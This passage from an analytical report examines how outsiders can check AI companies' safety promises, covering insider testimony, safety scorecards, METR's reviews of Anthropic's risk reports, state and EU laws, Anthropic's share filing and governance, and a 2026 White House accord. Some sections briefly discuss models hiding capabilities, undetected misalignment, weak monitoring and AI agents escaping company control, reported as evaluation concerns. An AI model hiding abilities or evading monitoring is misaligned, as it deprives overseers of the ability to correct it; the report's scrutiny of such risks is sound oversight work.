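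Robinson's main argument does not depend on inside information. Altman has openly defended gradual release as a way to learn from mistakes, so the two disagree about whether the mistakes will stay small enough to learn from. The break-in harmed another company, which supports Robinson's point about scale, but it happened during testing, so slower product releases would not necessarily have prevented it. Robinson's judgement of the culture is more informative because he worked on the documents meant to explain each launch to the public. He had also been at the company for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees.

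### How far to trust these accounts

The number of public critics is a poor guide to how many employees agree with them. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety researchers. At the first, 10 think executives ignore them, five of those leave, and four of the five speak publicly. At the second, 40 think so and 20 leave, but shares and confidentiality agreements keep 16 of the 20 quiet. Each company has four public critics, although four times as many researchers feel ignored at the second.

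People who leave also differ from those who stay. They may have left because they saw a problem more clearly, or because they wanted a different job. Campbell's team had closed, and Leike had lost a long dispute over resources. Those who stay may know about later improvements, but they depend on the company for their pay and often hold its shares. Musk paid for the lawsuit that produced much of the testimony, and his lawyers looked for critics. The trial is still a better source than complaints from one side, because OpenAI could cross-examine those critics and call its own witnesses.

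Agreement between insiders is stronger evidence if they did not get their information from each other. Sutskever said in an earlier deposition that many of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, so the two are not fully independent sources. Reports that collect existing accounts can also make it seem that there is more evidence than there is. Nolan noted that much of The OpenAI Files, which two watchdog groups compiled in 2025, had already appeared in the press.

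| Claim | Main insider sources | How independent they are | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman did not keep the board properly informed | Toner, McCauley, Sutskever, Zilis | Partly; three of them voted to fire him and the fourth is close to Musk | Altman calls the problems misunderstandings |
| OpenAI came to favour products over long-term safety work | Leike, Campbell | Fairly; they worked on different teams | Kolter has not seen profit put before safety |
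| Superalignment got much less compute than promised | Leike and several anonymous colleagues | Limited; most worked on or close to the same team | OpenAI disputes that it kept better chips for products |
| Altman misled Murati about a safety review | Murati | A single witness under oath | Altman doesn't think he has misled people in business |

The evidence is strongest for the first claim, about honesty and oversight, and weaker on whether OpenAI would have released different models if its leaders had behaved better. Murati's example comes closest to answering that question, but a proper review might have approved the same model.

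People who think the safety process works have less reason to write an essay about it. Kolter defended it in court, and Boaz Barak, who still works on safety at OpenAI, publicly praised the company's caution over Astra. Group letters include more of the current staff but can be hard to interpret. In 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees called for Altman's return, including Campbell, despite her worries about the company's direction. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter on pacing AI. It shows that people who still work at these companies are concerned too, but it was about the speed of the whole field.

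An anonymous survey like Boeing's would be more useful than another letter. Safety staff could say whether they had objected to a release in the past year, whether the objection changed anything, and whether they would feel safe objecting again. The survey would also reach people who never resign or speak to a reporter.

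## Scorecards, audits and legal duties that test a company's promises

Without an anonymous survey of staff, outsiders mostly have to judge AI companies by the documents they publish. Some researchers use these documents to score the companies. A few evaluators also see confidential material, and new laws penalise companies for publishing false statements.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

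In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights and study risks to society. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

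The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment on risks to society into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company earned a point only if its own public documents contained enough evidence for that indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

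The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), and Apple worst, with 4 (13.3 percent). Anthropic got 80 percent and Google 76.7. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged about 17 percent and 11 of them earned nothing. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but the scores it reports for individual companies are too low for that.)

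Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

The indicator on trust and safety teams was much harder to meet. A company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed, even though it had heavily publicized its safety teams. Inflection's pass is odd because most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

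Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports so that companies would control their own scores. This is fair to the companies but leaves out much of what matters most. OpenAI scored highest for a period that included GPT-4o's rushed safety tests and the dispute over Superalignment's compute, neither of which could lower its score.

The scores also can't show whether signing changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. Companies would have a reason to overstate what their commitments changed.

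### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers read evidence the Institute had collected up to 3 June, including companies' answers to a survey. They graded each area from A to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

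The table gives the overall results and four of the six areas. An A is worth 4 points and an F nothing.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
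| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The average grade in the Future of Life Institute's index was 1.27, roughly a D+. The weakest area was existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The three leading companies, which say they intend to build such systems, all got their worst grade in that area and their best for sharing information.

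The reviewers' advice is more useful than the grades for judging whether safety teams affect decisions. They want OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or any procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a release decision.

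The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers are known for serious concerns about advanced AI, and that the Institute has long campaigned on the subject. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own safety controls. This objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain an F for governance.

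Both scorecards mostly measure what companies disclose. Suppose an open company follows 12 of 20 good practices and publishes evidence for all of them, while a secretive one follows 18 but publishes evidence for only 9. The open company scores 60 percent, and the secretive one scores 45 percent despite being more careful. In the Institute's index, ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing. The four companies that ignored the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are among the five with the lowest grades. They may well be less careful, but a careful company that never answered questions would also get a poor grade.

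### What METR saw at Anthropic

Reviewers who can see confidential material can avoid this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents used inside these companies could start operating outside the companies' control. METR has since reviewed Anthropic in the most detail.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, which relied on a survey of 16 employees.

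Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is much longer, at 186 pages. Anthropic claims that its models probably can't hide strong abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It adds that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the misalignment that remains. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is of limited value when the question is whether models like Claude can be trusted.

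In October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because it trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The argument from limited capabilities weakens with each more capable model, so Anthropic will soon have to rely on the parts of its case that METR found unconvincing.

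After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's index, which shows that scorecards can miss this kind of gap.

The review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Letting a critic publish is some evidence of good faith, although news of a veto would probably have embarrassed Anthropic more than the review did.

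Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive information.

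Closer access soon led to a sharper disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous Risk Report. A threshold won't reliably trigger action if a company and its reviewers can disagree, based on the same evidence, about whether a model has crossed it.

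Anthropic left the October review intact but heavily redacted METR's November assessment of how AI affects Anthropic's research. Evaluators with better access learn more trade secrets, which helps explain the difference. METR is allowed to say when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish more than their overall judgement. Otherwise, other scientists can't tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly evaluators. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, also thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence instead of just checking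 those claims.

Other critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees.

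The autumn reviews suggest that these ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, which can order the bank to change what it does. METR can only tell the public that it found a problem, and only as far as Anthropic's redactions allow.

### How the law makes a false promise more expensive

California was the first American state to penalize frontier developers for breaking their safety promises. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

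The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes it a little safer for them to speak while still employed.

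New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets up an office to oversee developers. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped that ban, so the act mostly requires developers to publish their rules and follow them.

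Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show it some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. The office can demand further documents and fine companies for misleading answers, legal powers that METR lacks.

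| Law | Covers models trained with | Enforceable from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 operations | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | More than 10^26 operations | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable models | More than 10^25 operations, as a rule | August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

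A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour. Three percent of its revenue would be $600 million. The California fine is too small to deter a large developer by itself, but a state investigation could expose internal documents and damage the company's reputation.

The compute thresholds may be a bigger weakness. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so his figure may not be directly comparable. But some of the world's most capable models could fall outside California's rules for individual models. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold would still need a framework.

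SB 53 makes companies keep their promises but lets them decide what to promise, which gives them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says Anthropic did this by becoming the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with nothing binding about internal use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei says the separate document is needed for flexibility. If a company keeps its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another, readers should judge it mainly by the enforceable ones.

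Amodei also cites SB 53 as evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because the company supported the bill when AI regulation was very unpopular and argued for a stronger version. Calvin points out that Anthropic has since shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. The draft was tougher than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better.

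The best-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the framework appeared to require protections against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. No public penalty appears to have followed.

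That dispute shows how a vague promise can protect a company even when the law makes the promise binding. Still, SB 53 requires OpenAI to explain significant changes to its framework in public, whereas before the law it could have ignored the complaint or quietly reworded the framework.

The laws also make it harder to attribute a company's safety frameworks to its mission. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Any company facing those deadlines would have done the same, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

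### What Anthropic tells investors

Companies face stricter liability for what they tell investors when they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. If a registration statement contains a false statement or leaves out an important fact, investors can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to mislead them. For a misleading blog post, they would normally have to prove that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless.

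Lawyers therefore fill these filings with possible risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The omission is partly because the law requires companies to disclose dangers to the investment. The threat of shareholder lawsuits also gives companies little reason to disclose the risk of a catastrophe that would kill most people, since few shareholders would survive to sue.

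Anthropic's S-1 filing differs clearly in tone from Amodei's public warnings of catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for its mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

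On slowing down, he reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. He also finds that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic could reconcile this plan with Kaplan's warning about self-improving AI by keeping people in charge of the process, but investors and the public are hearing about quite different parts of it.

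Anthropic has acted more cautiously since the filing than this reading suggests. In November it announced two pauses, one in pretraining and one in general releases, without waiting for an agreement among developers. Both were modest, but they are evidence against the idea that the investor document reveals what the company is really like and the essays are just for show.

False statements are riskier for the company in the filing, which is a reason to put more trust in the facts it reports, such as the roughly $800 billion in compute commitments that Mowshowitz takes from it. The company has about $131 billion on hand, so future revenue or new investment will have to cover most of those commitments. There is less reason to put extra trust in the filing's descriptions of the company's character, because courts tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism, which they call puffery, on the grounds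 that no sensible investor would rely on it.

American regulators have punished companies for exaggerated claims about AI that could be checked. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI. A regulator can find out whether a firm's software exists, but it would find it much harder to prove that a company did not put safety first.

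### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

The filing gives more detail about who controls the company. Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* describes an arrangement that gives public shareholders almost no say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

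The trust's power has no end date, but it can change. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. For a disputed release, the arrangement would work roughly like this:

| Who | What they could do about a release | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve or refuse it | The board can replace the chief executive |
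| Board | Replace the chief executive, or refuse approval in the one case where the scaling policy requires it | The trust elects most directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect different directors, or refuse approval in the same case | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Founders | Outvote other shareholders on most matters | They need employees' support against the trust |
| Public shareholders | Sell their shares or sue | They have almost no voting power |

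If the trustees wanted to stop a model that the chief executive had approved, they would usually have to work through the board, which could easily take longer than the release. Amodei, the chief executive, is also a founder, so he shares the power to overrule the trust that is supposed to restrain him. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so it is unclear whether the trustees would recognise a dangerous release in time.

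The structure does protect Anthropic from one kind of commercial pressure, because shareholders angry about a delay can't vote the founders out. So if the company releases a model too early, it will have trouble blaming its investors, although it will still need customers and money for compute.

Listing the shares will also make it easier to sue over Anthropic's public benefit. In Delaware, shareholders of a private benefit corporation need 2 percent of the shares to bring such a case, or about $19 billion worth at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic had reached by June. Once a company is on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough. These lawsuits would still be hard to win because directors have discretion, and investors who find the company too cautious could also bring them.

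### The White House accord and a private standards body

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary promises. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

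These deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which had no way to monitor compliance. In January, anyone will be able to check whether each company has named a team and an auditor. For most of the six, though, naming a team will show very little, because they have had safety teams for years. SpaceX is a more informative case, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no meaningful safety team at xAI in June. If SpaceX has one by the deadline, the reason will probably be the accord rather than the company's mission.

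With enough access, an auditor could verify that a safety team exists and also check whether the company ran the tests in its framework before a release, whether safety staff objected, and who overruled them. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. Anthropic already works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which would probably not all define an audit the same way.

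It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. Under the accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, as the factories normally did.

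Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they want to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could settle technical questions that companies now answer differently, such as how to compare their pretraining losses. It could also define a passing result on a dangerous-capability test and check whether its members' models passed, but it could do little about developers that don't join.

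Other industries have tried regulating themselves, with mixed results. American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found no evidence that members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a company could join for the reputation and carry on as before.

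The American nuclear industry did better with the inspection body it founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Member companies take the body's ratings seriously partly because a government regulator can shut down their plants. No American agency has comparable power over the training of AI models, but the government can stop a release in other ways, as it did in June when export controls took Fable 5 off the market.
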